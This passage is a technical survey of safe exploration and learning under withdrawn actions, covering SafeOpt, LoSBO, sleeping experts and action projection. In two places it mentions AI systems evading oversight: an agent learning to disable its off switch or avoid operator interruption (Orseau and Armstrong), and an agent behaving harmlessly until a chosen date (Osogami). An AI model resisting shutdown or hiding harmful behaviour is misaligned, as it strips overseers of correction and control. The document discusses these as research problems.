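An unlucky start can have a similar effect to an attack. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove and would never again sit on a cold one. Even without a ban, a learner that avoids an option has no chance to correct a low opinion of it, so the evidence is lopsided, as it is under a shrink-only rule. They show that this biases learners against risky and unfamiliar options in particular.

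The learner doesn't have to avoid the option completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) considers an option whose rewards have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The learner tries the option twice, then ten more times if the average reward is positive and only once more otherwise.

Suppose an option's true average reward is zero. If a learner's first two rewards average +1 and it tries the option ten more times, its expected final average falls to 1/6. If the first two average −1 and it tries only once more, its expected final average rises only to −2/3. A bad start therefore influences the final estimate more, and the expected average over all learners is −0.141. If the learner makes no further tries after a bad start, which amounts to a ban, Denrell's formula gives −0.235.

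The two cases differ more in the long run, because only a learner that keeps trying the option will eventually correct its estimate.

Denrell finds that when learners rationally allow for the small sample, the bias disappears on average but not for most of them. If rewards and prior beliefs are normally distributed, the average belief of Bayesian learners equals the true average across options. But if learners sample more after a good start, more than half end up with beliefs below that value, while a minority end up far enough above it to compensate.

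Stopping early is not necessarily a mistake. Denrell points out that continuing to test an option that looks much worse than its rivals wastes effort. Denrell and March find that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias but also makes a learner more likely to persist with options that really are bad.

Experiments with people suggest the effect depends on what is at stake. In *The road not taken* (2026), participants chose between two identical options after misleading early evidence had favoured one. The bias toward that option lasted when they were trying to avoid an unpleasant event, but not when they were trying to earn money. PsyPost's *How first impressions can trap us into making suboptimal decisions* describes earlier experiments in which an early preference could persist even when the other option was better.

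### Testing discarded options again

The obvious remedy is to occasionally retry discarded options. A London Underground strike in February 2014 tested this when it closed 171 of the 270 stations for some or all of two days, forcing many commuters to find other routes. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, used travel card records to see who kept their new route afterwards.

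Larcom and colleagues looked at commuters who had made the same journey on all ten working days before the strike. Those who travelled differently during the strike were 5.4 percentage points more likely than the others to be using a new route a week later, but they may have been more willing to change anyway. When the researchers instead compared commuters by whether the strike had closed their usual stations, the difference was 2.6 points, although they think this method underestimates the effect.

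About 95% of the commuters affected by the Tube strike gained nothing from it, according to a World Economic Forum article (2015). But the gains to the rest lasted so much longer than the strike that they outweighed the total losses. This is encouraging for re-testing, though a bad Tube route wastes only some time.

Suppose the learner discards the better of the two options, with averages of 0.6 and 0.5, early in a run of 100,000 rounds, then uses a fixed share of later rounds to test it again. If the learner ignores the old data, 400 new tests are enough to put the option's average about four standard errors above 0.5, and the learner restores it. If the learner keeps the 255 false zeros, the option needs 1,275 new tests before its average passes 0.5.

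| Share of rounds spent re-testing | Loss if the discard was right | Loss if it was wrong, old data ignored | Loss if it was wrong, old data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9,950 | 9,950 |
| 1% | 100 | 4,000 | 9,850 |
| 5% | 500 | 800 | 2,400 |

Re-testing 1% of the time is almost useless if the learner keeps the corrupted data, because the run ends before the new evidence outweighs the old. Ignoring old data is also risky, because an adversary who knows when the re-tests happen can corrupt them too. Choosing the re-test rounds at random increases the amount of corruption the adversary needs, for the same reason as in Probabilistic Sequential Shrinking.

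Re-testing breaks the shrink-only rule, but the permission set can still settle if the designer limits how often each action may return. If the robot with 40 state-action pairs could restore each pair once, there would be at most 80 removals and 40 restorations, after which its learning problem would stop changing.

The case for re-testing is weaker when the learner removed an action because of damage. In the table, each unnecessary test loses the learner 0.1 of a reward, but re-testing a dangerous grip may break a glass. A designer could run such tests in a simulator or under closer supervision, or restore the action only after finding a fault in the sensor that reported the damage.

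## The opposite rule, in which the safe set only grows

If one bad trial could injure someone, a designer may not want the learner to discover unsafe options by trying them. The alternative is to start with a few options known to be safe and permit others as evidence accumulates that they are safe too. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that does this. One of the paper's applications was therapy for spinal cord injuries, where electrical stimulation can restore muscle activity but a bad choice of electrodes is often painful.

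### How SafeOpt certifies a new setting

Suppose a stimulator has a single dial, and each setting x produces an unknown average muscle response f(x), which we call its score. The learner looks for the setting with the highest score, but it must never try one that scores below a threshold h.

The designer first supplies a seed set of at least one setting known to be safe. Without it, even the first trial could be unsafe. The designer also supplies a smoothness limit L, such that the scores of two settings a distance d apart differ by at most L × d.

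SafeOpt models the scores with a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which nearby settings tend to have similar scores. After each trial, the model gives every setting an estimated score and a standard deviation, which is small near settings the learner has already tried. SafeOpt uses these to calculate a confidence interval for each score, from a lower bound l(x) to an upper bound u(x). It then certifies a new setting x′ if some setting x that it has already certified satisfies

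l(x) − L d(x, x′) ≥ h

The left side is the lowest plausible score at x minus the largest possible drop between x and x′.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the learner has tested setting 1.0 and found a lower bound of 0.9, and L is 1. SafeOpt certifies every setting within 0.4 of 1.0, so the learner may now use any setting from 0.6 to 1.4.

If the true slope can be as steep as 2, the score at 1.4 may be as low as 0.9 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.1, which is unsafe. With the correct limit, SafeOpt would have certified only the settings from 0.8 to 1.2. SafeOpt cannot detect the mistake until the learner tries a setting in the wrongly certified range.

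Choosing too high a value for L is safer but can stop the expansion early. If the dial moves in clicks of 0.1, certifying the next click requires a lower bound of 0.6 with L = 1 and 0.7 with L = 2. With L = 2, the set stops growing once the lower bounds at its edge can't reach 0.7, even if the next few settings are safe.

### Choosing the next trial

SafeOpt has to divide its trials between extending the certified set and finding the best setting inside it. A certified setting is a potential expander if a score as high as its upper bound would certify a new setting. For example, if setting 1.4 has an upper bound of 1.2, a good result there could certify settings up to 2.1. A certified setting is a potential maximiser if its upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound, so it could still be the best. SafeOpt tries the setting with the widest interval in either group.

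Sui and colleagues compared this with a simpler rule that always tries the certified setting with the highest upper bound. On 100 random functions, the simpler rule did worse on average because it sometimes skipped low-scoring settings at the edge of the certified set, which it had to test to expand the set.

SafeOpt cannot cross an unsafe gap. If every setting between 1.8 and 2.2 scores below 0.5, it will never reach an excellent setting at 2.5. Sui and colleagues therefore compare its result with the best setting a learner could safely reach from the seed set. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting and gets within ε of this benchmark after a finite number of trials.

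They also tested SafeOpt on recorded film ratings, with the average rating as the safety threshold. One user had given *Return of the Jedi* five stars. Starting from that film, SafeOpt recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which the user had rated above the threshold. An algorithm with no safety rule first fell below the threshold with its fourth recommendation, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*.

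### Why the set never shrinks

A lower-than-expected measurement pulls the estimate down, so a new interval can be lower than the previous one. SafeOpt therefore keeps only the values that lie in every interval so far. The table shows how this might work for setting 1.0, with h = 0.5 and L = 1.

| Round | New interval | Intersection so far | Certified distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 to 1.3 | 0.5 to 1.3 | 0 |
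| 2 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.7 to 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.4 |

The intersection keeps the lower bound from ever falling, so a setting that passes the test once will always pass it. Without the intersection, the certified distance would have dropped to 0.2 in round 3.

SafeOpt's safe set can also be described in terms of the functions that fit all the intervals so far. Each trial may rule out some of these functions, and none ever comes back. A setting is certainly safe if its score is at least 0.5 under every remaining function, and this condition gets easier to meet as fewer functions remain. So SafeOpt applies a shrink-only rule to the possible functions, and the permission set grows as a result.

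The counting argument for shrink-only rules also works in reverse, so with finitely many settings the permission set eventually stops growing.

The intersection also makes some errors permanent. Suppose the true score at setting 1.0 is 0.6, but a run of lucky measurements produced the round 4 interval. Later measurements may point to 0.6, but the lower bound stays at 0.9, so SafeOpt keeps certifying setting 1.4, where the score could be as low as 0.2.

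The intervals must therefore hold for every setting in every round, as in elimination by confidence bounds. Sui and colleagues guarantee this with probability at least 1 − δ by making each interval extend √β standard deviations on either side of the estimate, where

β = 2B + 300 γ log³(t/δ)

Here t is the round, γ measures how much one could learn about the function from t trials, and B limits how complicated the function can be. If B and γ are both 1 and δ is 0.05, the first interval extends about 90 standard deviations each way, which is wider than most engineers would use.

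After SafeOpt tries a setting that it wrongly certified, the setting's upper bound may fall below the threshold. The setting then can't be a potential expander or maximiser, so SafeOpt never tries it again. But the setting stays in the certified set, so another program that used the set as its list of permitted actions could still choose it.

### Exploring states instead of settings

SafeOpt can switch directly to any setting it has certified as safe, but a robot has to travel between states and may be unable to get back. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extends SafeOpt to this case. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, assumes that the robot knows where each action leads but not which states are safe.

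SafeMDP adds a state only if the smoothness rule certifies it, the robot can reach it in one step from the current set, and the robot can return to that set through certified states. The last condition is stricter than viability. A rover could sit at the bottom of a crater forever without damage, so the crater floor could belong to the viability kernel, but SafeMDP excludes the floor if the rover couldn't climb back out.

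Turchetta and colleagues simulated a rover on a 120-by-70-metre area of real Martian terrain that included a crater of this kind. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but they set the safety limit at 25 degrees, a rise of about 47 centimetres per metre. In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach. A version that ignored the return condition soon got stuck, and one that ignored the slope limit crossed the crater's edge and eventually attempted an unsafe move.

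The proof of safety doesn't cover this simulation, because Turchetta and colleagues used intervals of fixed width, with a multiplier of 2, and took the safe set from the current intervals instead of their intersection.

### Thirty flights with a quadrotor

In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) used a modified SafeOpt to tune the controller of a real drone, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. The controller had two adjustable numbers, which set how strongly the drone reacted to its position error and its speed. They divided the possible values into 10,000 combinations, including some that would certainly cause a crash. The algorithm started from one combination that was stable but performed poorly.

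In each experiment, the drone had to move one metre sideways, and the algorithm scored the drone's performance over five seconds. After 30 experiments, the algorithm had found a controller that made the move quickly and smoothly, and it had not tried any combination below the safety threshold. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which uses the same kind of model without a safety rule, would have begun with an unstable combination.

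The result is encouraging, but 30 experiments are too few to show that failures are rare. If each experiment independently had a 9% chance of failure, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing no failures in 30.

Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped the smoothness limit L because it was one more number to tune, and certified a combination whenever its own lower bound was above the threshold. They used a multiplier of 2 and recalculated the safe set from the latest intervals. The set can therefore shrink after a disappointing measurement, which makes it possible to remove a combination that was wrongly kept, but the set is no longer guaranteed to settle.

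### Bounds that engineers rarely know

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) write in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that, as far as they know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt replaced the theoretical interval with a convenient one, often with a fixed multiplier of 2, 3 or 4. This substitution invalidates the safety guarantee.

Newer formulas give much narrower intervals that are still valid, but they require an upper bound on the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a family of functions determined by the Gaussian process model. The norm is larger for functions that vary more sharply. Mathematicians understand it well, but Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive a numerical bound from what an engineer would typically know about a machine.

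A test of what happens when the limit is wrong used 100 random functions, each with a norm of 10. Each method ran 10,000 times per function, with 20 trials per run. Final performance is the score of the setting the method judged best, on a scale from the safety threshold (0%) to the true maximum (100%).

| Method | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
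|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, multiplier of 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm limit 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm limit 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, norm limit 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

The usual multiplier of 2 was unsafe in 2,862 of 10,000 runs on the worst function. The average was much lower, but a designer wouldn't know in advance which kind of function a machine had. Choosing a very high limit to be safe makes the intervals so wide that SafeOpt often can't start.

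The last row is Fiedler and colleagues' remedy, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO). It needs the smoothness limit L and a limit E on the measurement error. After measuring a score y at setting x, it adds every setting x′ for which

y − E − L d(x, x′) ≥ h

If the learner measures 0.95 at setting 1.0 and the error is at most 0.05, the true score is at least 0.9, so LoSBO certifies the same range as before, from 0.6 to 1.4. The safety proof is two lines long and uses no probabilities. LoSBO uses the Gaussian process only to choose which certified setting to try, so a bad model can lead to wasted trials but not unsafe ones.

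LoSBO did well in these tests, but it has no guarantee that it will explore everything it could reach. It is also still vulnerable to a wrong L. In the experiments, Fiedler and colleagues calculated the slope from the true function and added 10%, which nobody could do with a real machine. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that L and E are unknown too, and that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm. It proposes estimating the norm from data and deliberately overestimating it, and gives a proof of safety. *PACSBO* (2024) also estimates the norm from data.

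Estimating the limit is also difficult, as Fiedler and colleagues point out in the case of L, because the learner needs measurements to estimate the limit but needs the limit to know which measurements are safe. If the function changes slowly near the seed set and drops steeply further away, an estimate from early data will be too low. A slope limit has a physical meaning, so an engineer can sometimes derive one from the machine's design. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) confirms that engineers still have no comparable way to limit the norm.

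### Growing the set and certifying it on separate data

An algorithm can also certify an unsafe set as safe by testing it on the same data that suggested it. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*. They study sets of states in which an agent can remain for the next N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. A shield keeps the agent in the current set, and the algorithm tries to enlarge the set as the agent collects data.

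At each update, the algorithm finds a candidate set by running a cautious version of the viability kernel recursion on the data collected so far. The recursion produces each candidate by shrinking a set, even though the shield's set grows from one update to the next.

The algorithm then collects fresh data and checks the candidate set once. The candidate passes only if a cautious estimate from that data shows that every state in the set meets the requirement. If the estimate is valid with probability at least η for any set chosen before the data is collected, an unsafe candidate passes with probability at most 1 − η.

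The guarantee doesn't apply to a set chosen with the same data used to test it, because the search favours sets that look safe by luck. Suppose there are 100 unsafe candidates and each has an independent 5% chance of passing a test. A search for a passing set will find one with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. If the algorithm then tests that set on fresh data, the set has only a 5% chance of passing again.

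Hashimoto and colleagues require the certification data to come from a separate run, not from half of the learner's log, with its own random seed, fresh starting states and a data-collection policy that doesn't depend on what the learner has found. The learner must not train on these data, and every update needs a new batch. Even then, the chance of approving an unsafe set at some point grows with the number of updates.

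Hashimoto and colleagues also describe an optional rule that accepts a candidate only if it contains the whole current set, so that random noise doesn't shrink the shield. This rule could make one wrong approval very hard to correct. If the current set includes a state that makes it unsafe, the rule would reject a corrected candidate that leaves the state out, while a larger candidate that kept the state would usually fail certification. The shield could then be stuck with the unsafe state and unable to expand elsewhere. Without the rule, the corrected set could replace the old one.

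They tested the shield on a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb a hill. With DQN, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network, the car stayed within its limits throughout training in 9 of 30 runs without the shield and in all 30 with it. The shield also raised the number of runs that reached the goal from 23 to 28. With SARSA, the safety results were the same, but the number of runs that reached the goal fell from 23 to 20, probably because the shield prevented some of the fast movements needed to climb the hill. These experiments compare runs with and without the shield, so they don't measure the benefit of separate certification data.

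### Which errors become permanent

| | Shrinking set | Growing set |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted at the start | Everything | A few options known to be safe |
| Main early cost | Damage | Missed opportunities |
| False exclusion | Permanent | Can be corrected by adding the option |
| False retention | Can be corrected by removing the option | Permanent |

The permanent error under a growing rule is usually more dangerous, because it can cause damage repeatedly. It is also easier to discover, because the learner can still try the unsafe option and see the result. But the learner can't remove the option from a strictly growing set, even after seeing that result.

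Changes in the environment also affect the two rules in opposite ways. If a floor becomes slippery, a set that only grows still permits routes that are no longer safe. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (2018) therefore extends Turchetta and colleagues' approach to safety conditions that change over time.

Growing the set also requires an assumption about how similar the grips are, which shrinking it does not. The Flawless Inspector, which removes a grip once it breaks a glass, works even if the grips have nothing in common. SafeOpt could avoid breaking any glasses, but only if the designer can say how similar the grips are. If success with one grip is no evidence about the others, the set never grows beyond the seed.

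A similarity measure is especially hard to choose for AI agents that act in the open world. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, suggests using the number of actions an agent takes without human intervention. For instance, once there is enough evidence that all sequences of 999 actions carry very low risk, regulators could permit sequences of 1,000. Osogami compares this with the growing safe set of Sui and colleagues, and justifies it with a similar smoothness assumption.

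Allowing an agent one more action can have a large effect, because that action may complete a harmful plan. Osogami therefore assumes that no single permitted action can cause a catastrophe from a state reached by a very low-risk sequence of actions. This assumption is hard to establish by testing because, as Osogami notes, an agent might behave harmlessly until a chosen date. Regulators who had extended the agent's limit because of its harmless record would need to be able to reduce it again.

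As with re-testing, a designer can allow such corrections and still make the permission set settle by limiting how often each permission may change. But if each action may be added once and removed once, a removed action can never return, as under a shrink-only rule, so a false alarm about a certified action would forbid it permanently.

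## How a learner copes when its actions are withdrawn

In the cases so far, actions were removed because of evidence the learner collected or a model its designer built. Sometimes an outside party withdraws an action instead, as when a regulator bans a product or a supplier's contract expires. The learner then has to find the next-best option and correct any plan that relied on the lost action.

### Advisers who never return

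*Dying Experts* (Shayestehmanesh, Azami and Mehta, 2019) studies a learner that follows advisers who may be disqualified. Suppose a college uses K scoring programs to help with admissions. In each of T rounds, it gives each program a weight and then sees each program's loss, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how badly the program did. The college's own loss is the weighted average of these losses. From time to time, a regulator finds that a program discriminates and bans it permanently. The losses and bans may follow any pattern, including one designed to mislead the college.

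The best single program is not a sensible benchmark, because the regulator may ban it halfway through. Shayestehmanesh and colleagues instead compare the college with the best ranking of the programs. A ranking π follows its first program until the regulator bans it, then the next one still allowed, and so on. Write ℓ̂ₜ for the college's loss in round t and σₜ(π) for the program that π follows in that round. The ranking regret is

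R = Σₜ ℓ̂ₜ − min_π Σₜ ℓ(σₜ(π), t)

Suppose program A has a total loss of 4 in the 40 rounds before its ban, and program C has a total loss of 9 in the 60 rounds after the ban. The ranking that puts A first and C second has a loss of 13. If no ranking does better and the college's loss is 20, the college's regret is 7.

The standard method Hedge gives each program a weight, multiplies the weight by e^(−ηℓ) after a loss of ℓ, and relies on the programs in proportion to their weights. The learning rate η controls how fast the weights change. With K programs and no bans, its regret is of order √(T log K). If bans come on m dates the college can't predict, it can restart Hedge with equal weights after each date. The regret is then of order √((m + 1) T log K), and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The proof of this limit builds a sequence in which losses before a ban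 give no information about losses after it.

If the learner knows the order of removal, as an advertising broker does when it knows which contracts will expire first, its regret falls to order √(T (m + log K)). Regret can't fall below order √(mT), because each stretch between removals may contain only two good actions, both removed when it ends. The learner still has to find out which of the two is better, even if it knows when they will be removed. Knowing the whole order of removal therefore reduces regret by at most a factor of about √(log K), ignoring constants, which is 2.1 for 100 actions.

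### Keeping track of every ranking

Restarting after each ban throws away what the college has learned about the surviving programs. The college could instead run Hedge with every ranking as a separate adviser, but 20 programs have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rankings. Shayestehmanesh and colleagues found a way to get exactly the same result with only a few numbers per program.

The algorithm groups the rankings by their highest surviving program and stores each group's total weight. When the regulator bans a program, each ranking in its group moves to the group of its next surviving program. The order of the survivors has not yet affected these rankings' losses, so the algorithm can split the group's weight equally among the survivors without tracking individual rankings.

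For example, suppose three programs have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the regulator bans the first. Its weight is split equally between the other two, so each gains 0.25 and their new weights are 0.55 and 0.45. A restart would have made them equal. The work per round grows only in proportion to K.

If the order of removal is known, many rankings are redundant. Suppose the regulator will ban A, then B, then C, and never D. The six rankings that start with D all follow D throughout, so they count as one. Of the 24 rankings, only eight behave differently: four start with A, two with B, one with C and one with D. In general, if d₁, d₂, …, d_m programs disappear on the m dates and N survive, the number of distinct behaviours is

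N (d₁ + 1)(d₂ + 1) … (d_m + 1)

This is never more than 2^(K−1). The second algorithm gives each program a starting weight proportional to its number of distinct rankings. A will be withdrawn first, but it gets half the weight because following it leaves the most choices open for later.

Another version runs several copies with different learning rates. Its regret is of order √(T (l + 1) log K), where l is the number of times the best ranking has to switch programs. If the regulator never bans the best program, l is zero, no matter how many others it bans.

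### Advisers who come and go

If a banned program may return, the problem is called sleeping experts. *Regret Bounds for Sleeping Experts and Bandits* (Kleinberg et al., 2010) introduced the best-ranking benchmark for this case. Running Hedge on all K! rankings still gives the best possible regret, of order √(TK log K), but the shortcut of storing one total per group no longer works. When a program returns, only the rankings that place it above their current program should move back to it. Those rankings may have different losses from the others in their group, so the group's total doesn't show how much of the weight is theirs.

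There is strong evidence that no other shortcut exists. Shayestehmanesh and colleagues cite a 2014 proof by Varun Kanade and Thomas Steinke that an efficient algorithm for sleeping experts could also be used to efficiently learn DNF formulas, which are rules such as "(A and B) or (C and not D)", from examples. Kale and colleagues (2015), in *Hardness of Online Sleeping Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, describe learning these formulas as a long-standing open problem. The best method they cite takes time that grows roughly as 2 to the power of the cube root of the number of variables. *On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions* (2025) lists several standard assumptions, including that certain random logic puzzles are hard, any one of which would rule out an efficient method.

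One-way removal makes learning easier by reducing the computation it requires. When the number of ban dates is close to K, the regret bound for permanent bans is also of order √(TK log K), so in the worst case the college loses about as much as it would if programs could return. But with permanent bans it needs only a few operations per program, instead of a calculation that appears infeasible.

*Adversarial Online Learning with Changing Action Sets* (2020) proves that the hardness result still holds when exactly one option has zero loss in every round. It also gives efficient algorithms for a weaker, approximate form of regret.

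But the result depends on the benchmark. In *Near-optimal Per-Action Regret Bounds for Sleeping Bandits*, Nguyen and Mehta (2024) compare the learner with each option only in the rounds when that option was available, and obtain nearly optimal bounds even when an adversary chooses both the losses and the available options. This benchmark is less useful to a college deciding what to do after its favourite program disappears. Kale and colleagues also show that the problem becomes hard again if the options are whole routes through a road network whose roads close and reopen.

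The result also depends on the losses being adversarial. *Tighter Regret Bounds for Contextual Action-Set Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) studies a Markov decision process with fixed rewards and transitions, in which an adversary chooses the permitted actions for each episode and announces them beforehand. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode, K episodes and L possible permission tables, the regret is of order √(SAH³K log L), ignoring further logarithmic factors. This is close to the bound for a learner whose permitted actions never change.

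A shrink-only rule still helps slightly here. For the robot with 40 state-action pairs, a sequence of removals fixed in advance passes through at most 41 permission tables. If permissions may vary freely, there are up to 2⁴⁰ tables, and the bound is about 2.7 times larger. The difference is small, so for a robot on an unchanging floor, the main argument for making removals permanent has to be safety.

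### When the learner's own choices remove its actions

Permanent bans are manageable partly because they are few. *Sleeping Reinforcement Learning* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) constructs a much harder problem in which permissions shrink within each episode and reset before the next.

In one example, every action the agent takes becomes unavailable for the rest of the episode. After the agent has used half of its actions, the environment makes either a good or a bad final action available. One combination of remaining actions makes the good action slightly more likely. With 20 actions, there are 184,756 possible sets of ten, and the agent has to find the right one by trial and error. The regret of any learner in such problems can grow in proportion to 2^(A/4), where A is the number of actions.

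Learning can still be hard when the permission set only shrinks within an episode. If removals depend on what the agent does, it may have to learn the value of every combination of permissions, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of permissions. Drago and colleagues show that the main term of the regret does not have this exponential growth if the available actions are drawn independently at each step.

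### Correcting the update

Suppose somebody permanently closes the narrow aisle from the earlier example, which was worth 10 when the best alternative was worth 4. If the Q-learner's update still takes the maximum over all actions, its target for the previous move stays at 0.9 × 10 = 9. The corrected update takes the maximum over Pₜ(s′), the actions still permitted in the next state s′. With no reward for the move itself, this gives

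r + γ max_{b ∈ Pₜ(s′)} Q(s′, b) = 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6

If the previous state also has an alternative worth 7, an agent with the ordinary update keeps moving to s′ for the forbidden action. More experience won't fix this, because the agent can't take that action, so the action's table entry stays at 10. Drago and colleagues build the restricted maximum into their algorithms, as do Chen and Zhang.

The corrected agent also needs time to adjust, which is why reward drops temporarily after a shield update. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, the entry for the move falls from 9 to below 7 after five updates. But the convergence theorem requires a learning rate that shrinks, as it does when the agent averages all its past targets equally. If such an agent has already made the move 1,000 times, the entry takes another 589 updates to fall below 7. A late removal can therefore leave a learner with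 outdated values for much longer than an early one. A designer can avoid much of this delay by recomputing the affected entries from a stored model, or by raising the learning rate after each removal.

The learner may also be able to plan for a withdrawal before it happens. Boutilier and colleagues describe an agent that can earn 1/2 on every step by staying in its current state. It can also earn 1/2 by moving to a second state, where an action worth 1 is available with probability p. Otherwise, it earns nothing on the way back. An agent that plans as if the action were always available will move, and with p = 0.2 it averages 0.35 per step instead of 0.5.

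When availability is random in this way, an optimal policy can again be a ranking of the actions in each state, with the agent taking the first one available. The ranking is fixed because an action's value doesn't depend on which other actions are available at the time. Permanently removing an action can change the ranking because it lowers the value of every earlier action that leads to the removed one.

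### Learning from rejected actions

The corrected update assumes the learner knows which actions are permitted, but in many systems the learner finds out only when a controller overrides its choice.

Drago and colleagues give an example of how this ignorance can hurt an agent's performance. An agent can take a safe route at a cost of 2, or go to a gate that is open with probability p on each step. If the agent knows that the gate is closed, it can wait at a cost of 1 per step. If it doesn't know, it tries to go through and the controller stops it, at a cost of 2 per attempt. With p = 0.5, the gate is closed for one step on average, so the expected cost is 1 for the informed agent and 2 for the uninformed agent. With p = 0.4, these costs rise to 1.5 and 3, so the safe route is better for the uninformed agent.

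A rejection can also be a weak signal. *I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that* considers controllers that leave the agent in the same state, with no reward, when they reject an action. The Q-learning target for the rejected action is then γ times the value of the best action in that state. If the best action is worth 4 and γ is 0.99, the target is 3.96. A neural network needs a lot of data to learn such a small difference reliably.

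The proposed remedy adds a term to the training loss that pushes the value of each rejected action at least 0.1 below the values of the valid ones. A second network predicts which actions are valid, because the agent rarely sees exactly the same state twice. Ordinary deep Q-learning reached the exit about 20% of the time in a maze with 15 actions, only three of which worked in any given room, and succeeded about half the time in a text game with 46 commands. The modified learner attempted fewer forbidden actions and succeeded more often in both environments.

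### A filter in the environment or in the policy

When actions are continuous, the controller often replaces a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one, a method called action projection. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to train an agent with this method.

The designer can treat the filter as part of the environment, so that the agent proposes any action and learns from what happens. Alternatively, the designer can make the filter the last layer of the agent's policy, so that the training algorithm calculates how a change in the proposed action would change the executed one. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable values are the same in both cases. For algorithms such as A2C, which sample actions from a learned distribution and estimate only the values of states, the individual training updates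 are also identical.

For algorithms such as TD3, which learn one definite action for each state, treating the filter as part of the environment affects learning differently from treating it as part of the policy. Both approaches suffer from what Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing, where different proposals lead to the same executed action. For example, if the largest permitted steering angle is 20 degrees, proposals of 25 and 30 degrees both result in 20 and earn the same reward. If the filter is part of the environment, an accurate value estimate is flat above 20 degrees, so the agent has no reason to reduce its proposal. If the filter is part of the policy, a small change to a proposal above 20 degrees doesn't change the executed angle, so the training signal is zero.

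The second version of the problem is worse in practice because the filter's derivative is exactly zero, so it gives the agent no push back towards the permitted range. In the first version, the learned value estimate is never perfectly flat, and its errors can push the agent back by chance.

Markgraf and colleagues tested treating the filter as part of the environment and as part of the policy. The tasks were balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering around obstacles and managing a building's energy use. With TD3, treating the filter as part of the environment gave clearly better results on every task except the pendulum, where the two approaches were about equal. Several training runs with the filter in the policy failed to converge.

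Penalizing the distance between the proposed and executed actions reduces the problem. When the filter is part of the environment, the designer subtracts the penalty from the reward. When it is part of the policy, the designer can add the penalty directly to the training loss or train a second network to predict future penalties. With these changes, the better of the two policy-based methods matched or beat the environment-based one on all four tasks, but the policy-based approach took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. The main comparison uses the best of four penalty weights for each method, which a designer would have to find by experiment.

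These filters didn't change during training. If the permitted range were shrinking, the environment-based approach would probably have an extra disadvantage. If the limit fell from 20 degrees to 15, for example, a proposal of 20 would have a different effect, so its old value would be wrong. The policy-based approach stores values for executed angles. An angle of 12 degrees would have the same immediate effect under either limit, although its long-term value may fall if the new limit also applies later on the route.

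### Interruptions that the learner should ignore

If a withdrawal is temporary, a designer may not want the learner to adapt to it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or do the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. If the robot counts these interruptions as part of its task, it may learn to stay indoors even when the weather is dry. An agent might also learn to disable its off switch.

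Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as a period in which the operator's policy replaces the agent's own. They call a learner safely interruptible if its own policy approaches the one that would be optimal with no further interruptions.

Q-learning has this property because its update uses the best next action, whatever the agent does next. SARSA doesn't, because its update uses the action the agent takes. In the earlier example, suppose an operator forces the agent to take the action worth 4 half the time, instead of permanently withdrawing the action worth 10. SARSA's average target for the previous move is 0.9 × (10 + 4)/2 = 6.3, so it learns to prefer the alternative worth 7 and avoids the place where the operator interrupts it. Q-learning's target is still 9, which is correct here because the agent will be able to use the better action again, but would be misleading after a permanent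 removal.

SARSA needs only a small change to become safely interruptible. After an interruption, its update uses an action sampled from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operator imposed.

The guarantee requires that the usual conditions for Q-learning hold despite the interruptions and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The operator can't interrupt the agent on every visit to a state, but the probability of interruption can approach one. For example, if the agent explores with probability 1/√n when left alone on its n-th visit to a state, the operator can interrupt it with probability up to 1 − 1/√n, which is 99% on the 10,000th visit.

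Learning could be extremely slow under this schedule. With four actions and an operator who interrupts as often as the schedule allows, the proof guarantees only about 3.6 expected tries of each action in the first million visits to a state. Permanently removing an action violates the condition, because the agent never tries that action again.

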